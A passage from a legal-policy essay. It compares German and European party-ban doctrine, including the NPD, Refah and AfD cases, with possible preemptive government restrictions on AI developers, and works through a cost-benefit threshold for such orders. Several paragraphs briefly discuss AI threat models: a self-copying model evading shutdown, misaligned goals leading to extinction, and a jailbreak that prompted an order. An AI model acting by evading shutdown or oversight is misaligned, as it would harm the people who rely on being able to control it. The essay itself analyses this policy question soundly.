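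The judges' finding that the danger was imminent is less convincing. They relied on Refah's real chance of governing without coalition partners to restrain it. Yet the party had been out of government for about seven months when Turkey dissolved it, and no general election was due until late 2000. It had not introduced Islamic law during its year in office. The judges used "imminent" to mean that the party might well win sole power at the next election, which is closer to a potential danger than to an imminent one in the ordinary sense.

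In 2017 the German judges had to show that their own test was compatible with this case law. They argued that Strasbourg does not require a concrete danger, partly because it had accepted Spain's ban on the Basque party Batasuna without considering the party's size or importance. *Mixed Signals of Europeanization*, an article on the NPD ruling, argues instead that the German threshold, though higher than before, is still below the European one. The Batasuna ban rested on the party's support for terrorism, and a party that condones killings may be dangerous however few votes it gets, so it does not follow that a state may ban a peaceful party with little prospect of power.

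The Venice Commission, a body of constitutional experts that advises the Council of Europe, had proposed a stricter rule. Its December 1999 guidelines would allow a ban only if a party uses or advocates violence to overthrow the democratic order. The commission also advised governments to consider first whether the party is a real danger and whether a less drastic measure would be enough. The NPD cited the guidelines in its defense, but Germany's Federal Constitutional Court replied that they are not binding and that the European Court of Human Rights has never adopted the violence requirement.

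Courts can usually establish whether violence occurred, which is an advantage of requiring it before banning a party. The Nazis would have met this requirement before 1933, because their storm troopers fought in the streets. A party that planned to dismantle the courts and rig elections entirely through legislation would not meet it, even if its plans were clear and it was close to winning.

### The AfD in December 2026

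The AfD has the capacity the NPD lacked. It has members in the Bundestag and in 15 of the 16 state parliaments. In December 2026 Ulrich Siegmund, its leader in Saxony-Anhalt, became the first AfD politician to head a state government. The legal dispute is about the AfD's aims and how many of its members' statements represent the whole party.

Germany's domestic intelligence agency classified the AfD as "confirmed right-wing extremist" in May 2025, after treating it as a suspected case for several years. The agency's main reason was that the party's prevailing idea of the German people was based on descent. In the agency's view, the AfD did not regard citizens with roots in Muslim countries as equal members of the nation. The party sued three days later, arguing that the agency had taken polemical remarks out of context and that seven of the party's state branches were not under any classification.

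In February 2026, the administrative court in Cologne issued an interim order telling Germany's domestic intelligence agency to stop classifying the AfD as confirmed extremist until the court had decided the main case (VG Köln, *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen*, 2026). Shelton and Hallam (2026) report in *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD* that the judges saw evidence of potentially unconstitutional positions within the party, such as demands to ban minarets, but not enough to conclude, on a summary examination, that these positions dominated the party as a whole. The agency went back to treating the AfD as a suspected case, which still allows surveillance.

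Other courts have supported the authorities. In June a court in Hanover refused to suspend the domestic intelligence agency's decision to raise its classification of the AfD's Lower Saxony branch, according to Verfassungsschutz Niedersachsen's *Verwaltungsgericht Hannover lehnt Eilantrag der AfD Niedersachsen gegen Hochstufung durch Verfassungsschutz ab* (2026). Later that month Bavaria's highest administrative court, the Bayerischer Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), refused the AfD leave to appeal against a judgment that allowed the state's domestic intelligence agency to observe the party.

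A ban on the AfD remains possible after the Cologne order, although the party's lawyer said it was now "off the table". The order is provisional, concerns an intelligence agency's classification and does not bind the Constitutional Court. But an applicant would have to prove that the extremist statements represent the party as a whole, which the agency has so far failed to do in Cologne.

Only the federal government, the Bundestag or the Bundesrat can apply for a ban, and none has applied to ban the AfD, though pressure to do so has grown. In August at least 1,051 lawyers called for immediate proceedings (n-tv, *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD*, 2026). Later that month the defense minister, Boris Pistorius, and the premier of Baden-Württemberg, Cem Özdemir, asked for a legal review, though they did not expect a ban of the whole party (n-tv, *Pistorius und Özdemir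 werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren*, 2026). The Court can limit a ban to an organizationally independent part of a party, such as a state branch.

On the day of Siegmund's election, ten states backed a review, with no predetermined outcome, of the prospects for banning the AfD, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Bundesländer wollen Aussichten für AfD-Verbot prüfen* (2026). A working group of federal and state officials is to collect evidence first (Clasmann and Melcher, *Rückt ein AfD-Verbotsverfahren näher?*, 2026). In a May 2026 poll cited in Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, 47 percent opposed a ban and 38 percent supported one.

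### What the tests have in common

Courts in these cases repeatedly consider what the party wants, what it does, what it can achieve, how soon the harm might come, and whether a milder measure would work.

| Case | Aims | Conduct | Capacity | Closeness in time | Milder means | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRP, 1952 | Return to Nazi-style rule | Nazi-style organization and propaganda | Growing, but not part of the test | Not required | None available to the Court | Banned |
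| KPD, 1956 | Communist dictatorship | Actively combative | Very low, but no defense | Not required | None available to the Court | Banned |
| NPD, 2003 | No ruling | Evidence compromised by informants | No ruling | No ruling | No ruling | Case ended |
| NPD, 2017 | Unconstitutional | Systematic, but no pattern of violence | Too low | Concrete danger not required | None available to the Court | No ban |
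| Die Heimat, 2024 | Unconstitutional | Systematic | Not required | Not required | The measure was itself a milder one | No public funding for six years |
| Refah, 2003 | Incompatible with democracy | Leaders' speeches, some leaving force open | Very high | "Imminent", though an election was years away | Ban found proportionate | Ban upheld |
| AfD, December 2026 | Disputed | Disputed | High | No ruling | Surveillance in use; funding cut or partial ban possible | No application |

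Every successful restriction in the table rested on a finding about the party's aims and on conduct that showed it was pursuing them. How much weight courts gave to the party's capacity to achieve those aims depended on how severe the measure was and whether there was violence. They gave the least weight to how soon the harm might occur. None of these courts required harm to be expected within days or even months, and none tried to multiply its gravity by its probability, as some American judges have done in dangerous speech cases.

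The courts also differ on whether to consider measures milder than a ban. Under Article 21, German judges must dissolve a party that meets the conditions for a ban, and they may not consider separately whether dissolution is proportionate. Whoever files the application decides whether to seek a lighter measure. The Strasbourg court does examine proportionality. In a 2016 case about the DTP, a pro-Kurdish party, it found the dissolution excessive and pointed out that Turkish law would have allowed a cut in the party's funding instead.

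### Too weak to ban, then too strong

The potentiality requirement forbids banning a party while it is weak, but by the time a ban is lawful, the party may have enough supporters to make one politically impossible. It may also have gained influence over the bodies that would have to apply for the ban. The Bundesrat is one of those bodies, and as head of Saxony-Anhalt's government, Siegmund will have a say in how the state casts its four votes there.

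The Court saw part of this problem. It rejected the idea that a state must wait until a party's success is probable, because that would repeat the mistake of Weimar. Its own test is meant to allow a ban much earlier, when success first becomes possible. A small party that uses violence can meet the test at once. So the gap between "too weak" and "too strong" should be fairly wide, at least if the party's aims are obvious from the start and it grows slowly enough for a case to finish. The second NPD case took more than three years from application to judgment.

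The AfD, by contrast, began in 2013 as a party opposed to the euro and moved to the right as it grew. When the intelligence agency announced a preliminary examination of the party in January 2019, the AfD was already the largest opposition party in the Bundestag. The agency said then that it had only initial indications of extremism, too weak to justify secret surveillance. If the party's aims are unconstitutional today, there may never have been a time when it was both small and demonstrably extremist. A lower capacity threshold would not have helped, because the authorities lacked evidence of unconstitutional aims in the early years.

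The NPD's history is a reason not to regret every missed chance to ban a party. In the late 1960s the NPD had 61 seats in seven state parliaments and 28,000 members. That might well have satisfied the 2017 test, but nobody applied for a ban. The party narrowly failed to enter the Bundestag in 1969 and won no seats in any state or federal election for the next 35 years. A ban in 1968 would probably have looked like a success, and few people would have suspected that voters were about to reject the party anyway.

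## Does the case for acting early apply to AI developers?

The militant democracy argument justifies acting early only if all six of its premises hold, and some of them fit AI developers much better than others do. Legal scholars have extended the doctrine to social media, for example in *Applying Militant Democracy to Defend Against Social Media Harms* (Netanel, 2023) and *Social Media, Populism, and Militant Democracy* (Kerschnitzki, 2025), but hardly anyone seems to have applied it to the companies that build AI models. Wordliczek discusses AI as a way to repair democracy. In *Old Ghosts in the Age of AI*, Simon regards militant democracy as an early case of democracies eroding their own liberal principles, and argues that political uses of AI are now harming them too.

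### Is the window closing?

The doctrine assumes that some harms are irreversible and that waiting makes resistance harder. Barnett makes a similar argument about AI in *The Closing Window*. He imagines a system in which governments ban training above a set amount of computing power, gather most AI chips into monitored data centers and check one another's compliance. He identifies fifteen developments that could make this system costly or unworkable. These developments fall into four groups, which differ in how easily governments could reverse the damage and whom they would have to restrict to prevent it.

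| Group | Developments | Barnett's rating | Whom a government would have to restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Existing chips spread too widely to find; new production escapes tracking; owners defeat the monitoring | First two difficult to reverse; the third reversible | Makers, sellers and owners of chips |
| Training limits | Training spreads across small clusters; methods improve; new kinds of AI need less computing power; limits on research fail | Better methods and new kinds of AI almost impossible to reverse; the others difficult | Researchers in general |
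| Dangerous models | A developer trains one; its weights get out; a model that can run without human help gets out | Almost impossible to reverse | The developer |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI; companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; threats against violators lack credibility; power shifts between countries | Dependence and power shifts difficult to reverse; the others reversible | No particular developer |

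AI chips are a good reason to act early, because precautions are fairly easy to take now and would be much harder later. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers. Once smugglers and small buyers have scattered chips across many countries, governments would have to find them. Barnett suggests requiring that new chips work only after their location is verified, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. These rules resemble the interwar bans on private militias more than a party ban, because they would limit a means of doing harm for everyone in the market without singling out an organization.

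Improvements in training methods add to the time pressure but give little reason to restrict any one developer. Frontier companies and smaller groups all publish research on spreading training across many sites, so an order against one company would stop only its own contribution. Barnett accepts that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require limits on research too. Governments might enforce these by tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. That would burden many people who had done nothing dangerous and would come much closer to policing ideas than a cap on computing power.

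Only the third group directly supports action against a particular developer. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains its successors. If the model could also copy itself to new servers and evade attempts to shut it down, governments might never regain control. Barnett cites a RAND report that explores stopping such a system by using electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the global internet, and he thinks even these measures might fail. Permanently losing control of a model would be a clearer case of irreversible harm than a dictatorship, which may eventually end. But an order to prevent such a model from being built has to be issued before there is a finished model to test.

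The political developments are the weakest reason to act early. Dependence is a real concern, because *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure. If a government waits, essential services may come to depend on the model it wants to withdraw. But Barnett also counts public support for AI among the obstacles to restraint. In a democracy, the prospect of voters coming to value AI is a poor reason to restrict it early. Support may not grow either, since Barnett also notes that job losses and misuse could turn people against AI.

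### Danger without hostile aims

The courts that restricted political parties relied on findings about what those parties wanted. An AI developer may want only to make a safe and profitable product, and still build a model that criminals could steal or misuse, or that its own engineers could fail to control. In one respect, this makes early action easier to justify. The government doesn't have to call the developer an enemy or infer secret intentions from speeches, and a developer that means well may help fix the problem.

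The evidence is also harder to assess when a developer has no hostile aims. Judges could use a party's aims to predict what it would probably do with power. Without such aims, the main evidence left is capacity, and every frontier developer has plenty of that. An authority therefore needs other evidence connecting the model to the harm, such as a demonstrated way for an outsider to get past the safeguards and do serious damage. Otherwise, it has shown only that the model is powerful. The grounding of the 737 MAX is probably a closer precedent than any party ban, because it didn't require proof that Boeing intended harm. But the regulator acted after two crashes, and a preemptive restriction on AI might have to rest on less evidence.

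Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, worry more about the goals of the AI system itself. They expect that systems far more capable than people, if built soon, would by default pursue goals that conflict with human interests and would probably cause human extinction. If they are right, the AI system resembles the anti-democratic party in the original argument, except that it has no voters whose choice the government would override. However, the order would still restrict the developer, and it would be based on a disputed theory about systems nobody has built yet.

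### What rights would an order infringe?

Banning a political party takes away its members' right to compete for office and its supporters' chance to vote for it. An AI company has no right to compete for political power, so Kelsen's demand that every minority keep the chance to become the majority doesn't protect it. That makes early action easier to justify against an AI company than against a party. But companies do have property rights, and in the United States they may also have free-speech rights in their models.

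*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) examines how the US Constitution would limit model licensing and the classification of AI research as secret. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected because programmers used it to exchange ideas, though the court later withdrew the opinion. On that reasoning, the code that engineers write to train a model is probably speech, but the model's weights probably aren't, because people don't use those numbers to exchange ideas.

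Scholars also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that it does not, because nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating when a model produces text. According to TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment*, the outputs are information that the public has a constitutional right to receive. This argument has some force even if no one counts as the speaker, because a government that withdrew a model over its answers about politics would be controlling what citizens can read. It has less force when the model is breaking into a computer, because those outputs do much more than inform the user.

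If the First Amendment does protect outputs, the reason for restricting them matters a great deal. American courts are especially suspicious of laws that restrict speech because of its content. *Are Government Restrictions on AI Constitutional?* (2025), published in The Regulatory Review, raises this objection to limits on AI use. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon appears to be a test of content. Mark thinks such a test could still survive if the government drew it narrowly. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist groups, even by training them in peaceful dispute resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack.

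Orders that forbid publication in advance are much harder to justify. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. Stewart's standard is far stricter than the German requirement of potentiality, and few forecasts about AI could meet it. The speech objection is therefore much stronger against an order that stops researchers from publishing their ideas than against one that suspends a hacking service.

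In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which produces sexualized images of people, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged the ban, and an appeals court is now reviewing it. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects that the case may settle what state of mind makes an AI company liable. The ruling may help only a little with preemptive restrictions, because these images already harm people. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, advises building free-speech protections into any licensing of weights, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. That seems sensible, because including the protections would do little harm if they turned out to be unnecessary.

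Property rights are less of an obstacle. American courts usually accept economic regulation that has any rational basis, but the government must give the company a fair procedure, might owe it compensation, and can't single it out irrationally. In 2000 the Supreme Court allowed a homeowner to sue a village that had demanded rights over a 33-foot strip of her land in return for a water connection, when it had asked her neighbors for only 15 feet. An AI developer could bring a similar claim if officials ignored a rival with the same model and weaknesses, though courts rarely uphold such claims.

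### Rivals with the same capability

A restricted developer's customers may be able to switch to a rival's model within hours, whereas a banned political party's supporters need time to build another organization. This makes early action harder to justify, because the restriction burdens the developer just as much but prevents less harm.

The benefit of restricting one developer while others keep operating depends on the danger. If the government fears that criminals will misuse a model, they may need only one remaining supplier, and an order against a careful company could send them to a careless one. If it fears that a developer will lose control of its own system, stopping that developer removes that particular risk whatever its rivals do.

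An order can still gain time if the developer is well ahead of its competitors. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. Such a delay would do little good by itself, but if a model is good at finding software flaws, companies might be able to repair many of them in six months.

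The government could instead restrict every model with a given ability. This would cover domestic rivals and make favoritism harder, but it would cost much more and would not bind foreign developers. Barnett concludes that restraint has to be global, because a catastrophically dangerous model built anywhere would threaten everyone. If so, an order against one developer would do little to reduce the larger danger unless other countries also act or nobody else is close to building the same thing.

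### When the government is the danger

Loewenstein feared movements that had not yet taken power. With AI, the government that orders the restrictions might itself use the technology to entrench its rule. Barnett and Scher consider a project in which the US government races to develop advanced AI and control its development worldwide. They think centralization would limit misuse by criminals and terrorists, but that the project, in their own judgment, carries a high risk of war, loss of control and lasting harmful outcomes such as a stable authoritarian regime.

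A power to restrict only private developers could worsen this danger by letting the government remove its competitors. Barnett warns that states might stockpile chips before a ban takes effect and keep inspectors out of military data centers or classified research programs. Estonia's president set a worrying precedent when he used emergency powers against a fascist movement and then kept them.

This possibility makes early action harder to justify when the executive alone holds the power and its own agencies are exempt. It doesn't justify leaving private companies alone, because a company with a sufficiently powerful model could also use it to seize power, or sell it to someone who would. Barnett and Scher would rather build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development internationally. Even with an off switch, they rate the risk of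 a harmful lasting regime as medium.

### A reckless company, a careful one and a state agency

The comparison with militant democracy works best for a reckless developer. Suppose a company's own tests show that its model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, and it plans to publish the weights next week anyway. It may have no hostile aims, but its conduct shows that it won't prevent the harm voluntarily, so a temporary bar on publication seems justified. The case for a bar is weaker if comparable weights are already public. If the model isn't capable of serious harm, the developer is more like the NPD in 2017, which was objectionable but too weak to justify a ban.

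Restricting a dangerous model is harder to justify when its developer is careful. Good security and honest testing reduce the risk without removing it, so the government might still have grounds to act. But a cooperative company will often accept a milder measure, such as disabling one function or limiting access to approved users. If reporting a weakness leads to the loss of the whole model, developers and their partners will also have less reason to look for weaknesses or tell anyone about them. The government learned of the jailbreak behind its June 2026 order against Anthropic from Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors (Masnick, 2026).

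A state agency should in principle be the easiest of the three to restrict, because it has no rights against the public, only the powers that the law gives it. An agency building tools for mass surveillance or repression would also come closest to the threat that militant democracy was meant to stop. But it would be the hardest to restrict in practice, because the program may be secret and the executive would have to act against itself. Officials would also argue that stopping the agency would let a foreign rival get ahead. The START treaties show that secret sites can be inspected, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. A domestic law would need comparable monitoring by inspectors who don't answer to the agency or its minister.

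### The case for resilience

A different response is to focus less on stopping particular models and more on making society able to withstand them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) defend this approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will determine how fast it affects society. They call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and want it to become central, alongside serious reform of institutions.

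Kapoor and colleagues think many AI executives and their fiercest critics wrongly treat capability as nearly all that matters. This leads the executives to promise a century of progress in a few years, and the critics to see slowing AI as the main way to stay safe. Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who would fit AI into existing institutions without changing them. They think resistance to self-driving cars delays a technology that is already safer than human drivers.

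They object to relying on restrictions because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If that is right, better protection for hospitals, elections and power grids would help against models from any source, including thieves, foreign developers and the government's own agencies. It would also be useful even if the forecasts of disaster proved wrong, and it would be much harder for an official with a grudge to abuse than a power to shut down a company. Malkopoulou and Norman similarly argued for preferring social reform to party bans.

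Kapoor and colleagues also question how close AI is to automating its own development. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check success and open-ended work. In their first trials of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. These rejections are a reason to doubt that a runaway cycle of self-improvement had begun, though they are weak evidence about the next generation of models. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the trials regularly.

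Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to resilience. Developers have an obvious interest in a policy that lets them keep releasing models while others do much of the adapting, though that doesn't make the policy wrong. Pendleton and colleagues find that this adaptation is lagging in US infrastructure, where operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

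Some attacks may also be much easier to launch than to defend against. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about relying on defensive technology for this reason, and give biological weapons as their example. A society can't recover from extinction, and it may have few ways to recover from a government that uses AI to make itself permanent. The argument for stopping an AI actor early still holds for these dangers, despite the case for resilience. It is much weaker for fraud or ordinary cybercrime, where people can detect and repair the damage.

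The two approaches are often compatible. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change can give people valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. A government might delay the release of a model that finds software flaws until the makers of widely used programs have had a chance to fix theirs. Such a delay is easier to defend than an open-ended ban because officials can explain its purpose and outsiders can check whether the software makers are using the time.

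## How probable must a disaster be before a stop is worth its cost?

Whether a government should order even a short delay depends on how likely the disaster is, how much of it the delay would prevent, and what the delay would cost. A simple formula connecting these quantities shows which matter most, but nobody knows the numbers well enough to settle a real case with it.

### The threshold

Let p be the probability of the disaster if the government does nothing, and L the loss it would cause, with deaths and injuries converted into money. The expected loss from doing nothing is p × L. A restriction rarely removes the whole danger, so let e be the share of the loss that it would avert. Let C be the cost of the restriction to users and the developer. Let A be the expected cost of officials misusing the power, in this case or in a later one that relies on this one as a precedent.

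With the restriction in place, the expected loss falls to p × (1 − e) × L, but society also bears C and A. The restriction is worthwhile if all this comes to less than p × L, which is true when

p × e × L > C + A

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the lowest probability that justifies acting:

p > (C + A) / (e × L)

Suppose, for illustration, that suspending a model would cost $2 billion and the disaster would cost $500 billion. If the suspension would avert half the loss and there is no risk of abuse, the threshold is 2 / (0.5 × 500), or 0.8 percent. A government could be 99 percent sure that no disaster would occur and still be right to suspend the model. If rivals sell similar models, so that suspending this one would avert only 5 percent of the loss, the threshold rises to 8 percent, even though the model is just as dangerous.

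The risk of abuse raises the threshold further. For example, if there is a 1 percent chance that the precedent leads to political control of the industry, and that control would cost $300 billion, then A is $3 billion.

| Expected cost of abuse (A) | Threshold if the order averts half the loss | Threshold if it averts 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 8% |
| $3 billion | 2% | 20% |
| $8 billion | 4% | 40% |

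If A is $23 billion and rivals are capable, the threshold reaches 100 percent, so even a certain disaster would not justify the order. If the order would drive customers to a more careless developer, e could be negative, and no probability of disaster would justify it.

The value of A depends partly on how legislators write the law. If a court can review an order and the order expires unless renewed, abuse is less likely and the threshold falls. A government that wants to act on early evidence therefore has a reason to accept such limits, though officials will be tempted to leave A out because few of them expect to abuse their own powers.

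Even when a restriction passes the threshold, a milder one may be better. Suppose that extra filters on the same model would cost $200 million and avert 30 percent of the loss. They are worthwhile at any probability above about 0.13 percent. Replacing them with a suspension would cost another $1.8 billion and avert another 20 percent of the loss, or $100 billion, so the switch is worthwhile only at a probability above 1.8 percent. At a probability of 1 percent, a suspension is better than doing nothing but worse than the filters.

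### When to wait

Waiting can also be better than acting at once if better evidence is coming. In the original example, with no risk of abuse and a p of 2 percent, suspending the model now would avert an expected loss of $5 billion at a cost of $2 billion. But suppose a month of testing would establish for certain whether the model would cause the disaster. There is a 98 percent chance that the tests would show that it would not, which would save the cost of the suspension, so the expected saving from waiting is almost $2 billion.

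While the government waits, some of the avertable loss may become unavoidable. If that share is a tenth, the expected cost of waiting is $500 million, and the government should wait. If it is half, the cost is $2.5 billion, and the government should act now. The two choices are equally good when the share is about 39 percent. Real tests are much less conclusive than this imaginary one, which makes waiting less valuable, and waiting has no benefit if nobody is collecting evidence.

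A third choice is to suspend the model only while the tests run. In the example where waiting would mean a tenth of the avertable loss could no longer be prevented, suspending the model for a month is better than leaving it unrestricted during the tests if the suspension costs less than $500 million.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has defended this kind of temporary step in several works on environmental risk. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) compares it to buying a financial option. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. But *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. One approach he describes, from environmental economics, focuses on the value of staying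 flexible.

By that measure, a short ban on publishing a model's weights is worthwhile, but destroying the weights or bankrupting the developer is not. The option argument supports only brief, reversible orders.

### Learned Hand's formula

American judges tried a rule much like this one and later abandoned it. In 1947 Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, wrote that a barge owner was negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the possible injury multiplied by its probability. Three years later he applied similar reasoning to eleven leaders of the American Communist Party whom a jury had convicted under the Smith Act. The act made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government or to organize a group that did so. Prosecutors had not accused the eleven of any violent act or of attempting a revolution.

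Since 1919 the Supreme Court had asked in many speech cases whether the words created a "clear and present danger". Hand had to decide when a conspiracy whose members might wait years to act became a present danger. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States*, he asked how long a government "must wait" after discovering such a conspiracy. He answered that judges should weigh "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" against the restriction of speech needed to avoid it. The University of Baltimore's *Dennis v. United States*, a teaching page on the case, reports that he still privately preferred a more protective approach he had taken in 1917, but felt bound by the Supreme Court's precedents.

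In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four justices, adopted Hand's formula and said the government need not wait until "the putsch is about to be executed". The Strasbourg court later reasoned similarly about Refah.

Vinson did not apply the formula consistently. He measured the gravity of the evil by the overthrow of the government, which he treated as a threat to everything else society values. But he refused to make the probability of success the criterion, because even a doomed attempt would do harm. In effect, he combined the loss from a successful revolution with the probability of an unsuccessful one. A regulator would make the same mistake by multiplying the cost of human extinction by the probability of a serious cyberattack.

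The evidence of danger was also thin. Vinson cited the party's discipline, uprisings in other countries and tense relations with communist states. He dismissed the fact that the defendants had attempted nothing in the three years covered by the indictment. Justice William Douglas, dissenting, found no evidence in the record that the defendants could endanger the country. He doubted that the Communists could win a single village in an election. He also thought waiting was safe, because the FBI knew who the party's followers were and could arrest them overnight if war came.

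Justice Robert Jackson voted to uphold the convictions but thought judges couldn't make the forecast that a danger test required. They would have to predict how well propaganda would work, when the party would strike and how fast the government might decay, and their answers would reflect only their "own political predilections". He concluded that the test should not apply to an organized conspiracy, because by the time the danger was imminent it would be too late to act. It seems at least as reasonable to conclude that if judges can't make the forecast, they shouldn't let the state imprison people based on it.

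Jackson also doubted that the convictions would do much good. "Communism will not go to jail with these Communists," he wrote. He cited a survey by Loewenstein as evidence that bans had failed in Europe, although Loewenstein had recommended such bans. In the formula's terms, Jackson thought e was low. Hand's version has no separate term for e or for the risk that the government will misuse its success, so a judge could apply it faithfully and overlook both.

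### Why the Court turned to imminence

The U.S. Supreme Court changed course in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader had invited a television reporter to a rally where twelve hooded figures, some of them armed, burned a cross. He told the camera that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government continued to suppress white people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The justices reversed the conviction. They held that a state may punish someone for advocating force only if the speech is directed to producing "imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

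Under this test, a very grave evil no longer makes up for a low probability. The Court did not overrule *Dennis*. It said in a footnote that *Dennis* had rested on the same principle, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Vinson's view that the government need not wait until a putsch is about to begin.

Requiring imminence protects people from the fears of those who judge them. Looking back over fifty years of cases, Douglas wrote that the threats had been "often loud but always puny". Predictions about next week are also easier to make and check than predictions about the next decade. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in 1927 that the remedy for a dangerous idea is more speech if there is time to answer it with discussion. This makes imminence a rough rule about the value of waiting, under which the state should use gentler remedies while they are still available.

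The last argument is weaker for AI. Debate can't stop a stolen model from attacking a power grid, and the last chance to prevent an attack may come long before it happens. If a developer publishes dangerous weights and criminals use them a year later, an authority that waited until the harm was imminent would have acted almost a year too late. It would make more sense to ask whether the last chance to prevent the harm is close. The authority should have to name the event after which an order would no longer work, such as the publication of the weights. If it can't name one, it probably has time to gather more evidence.

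### When the loss is enormous

Hand's formula and the threshold formula share a more basic defect, which is that almost any p justifies a restriction if L is large enough. Phillips-Robins's 2022 paper for the Institute for Law & AI, *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, cites the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" that human extinction would cost $600 trillion. Putting that figure into the earlier example, where an order costs $2 billion and averts half the loss, lowers the threshold to about 1 in 150,000. Nobody can tell whether a particular model's chance of causing extinction is above or below that, so anyone who thought extinction was possible at all could approve an order against almost any developer.

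Philosophers use the term fanaticism for the problem that tiny chances of enormous outcomes come to dominate every decision. Some scientists suggested that particle accelerators had a minute chance of creating a "strangelet", a clump of quarks that could collapse the Earth into a hyperdense sphere. If that suggestion were enough to justify a stop, regulators should have halted all particle accelerator research.

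Any particular limit on L is hard to justify. Treating extinction as an infinite loss is implausible, since people accept some risk of death in return for other things. But if regulators choose a finite number, the result depends heavily on which one. The problem is worse for disasters such as pandemics and wars, whose distributions are "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would predict. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that, under certain standard assumptions, a fat enough tail makes the expected loss infinite, which implies that society should spend nearly everything it has on prevention.

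Ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff doesn't work well either. Most people would choose a 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives over a certainty of saving one. They would probably also accept a slightly lower chance of saving vastly more. If each such trade is an improvement, a long enough series of them ends with a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Anyone who refuses that final gamble has to say which earlier trade was wrong.

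Phillips-Robins offers a better answer, which is to believe extraordinary claims less readily. An official may find it plausible that a policy would save ten lives, but a claim that it would save billions is more likely to rest on a mistake in the analysis. When an estimate is very uncertain, the official should rely less on it and more on how similar policies have turned out. On some models, the expected benefit then falls as the claimed benefit grows.

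This reply works well against someone who only asserts that a model could end the world, but less well against Barnett and Scher, who have given reasons for thinking extinction likely. The disagreement with them is about those reasons. Even so, p in the formula is the probability that one model causes a catastrophe over a limited period, not the probability that AI eventually will, and e is what one order would achieve. Phillips-Robins would also require a plausible qualitative case whenever the numbers depend on a tiny chance of a huge loss. For an AI model, that case should lay out the specific steps from the model to the disaster, so that outsiders can check each one.

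### Precaution has risks too

Some people would avoid these calculations by adopting the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes two well-known versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version is fully compatible with the formula. A stronger version, from the 1998 Wingspread conference, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect have not been fully established scientifically.

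In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) rejects the strong version of the principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001 percent chance of a serious defect that the trials missed. A regulator required to avoid the worst case would have to reject the drug, and people would die of heart disease as a result.

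The same is true of AI. Stopping a model might prevent a disaster, but it might also delay a cure, give the lead to a less careful developer, or even help a government acquire the lasting control over AI that Barnett and Scher fear. That last outcome is unlikely in any one case, but it could do almost as much harm as the disaster. An official who counts remote catastrophes in L must also count them in C and A, and the threshold may then be far from 1 in 150,000.

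Sunstein's *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) supports precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. His reasons include that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off measures with immediate costs and much later benefits. Both are reasons to correct for bias when weighing p × L, rather than to replace the calculation.

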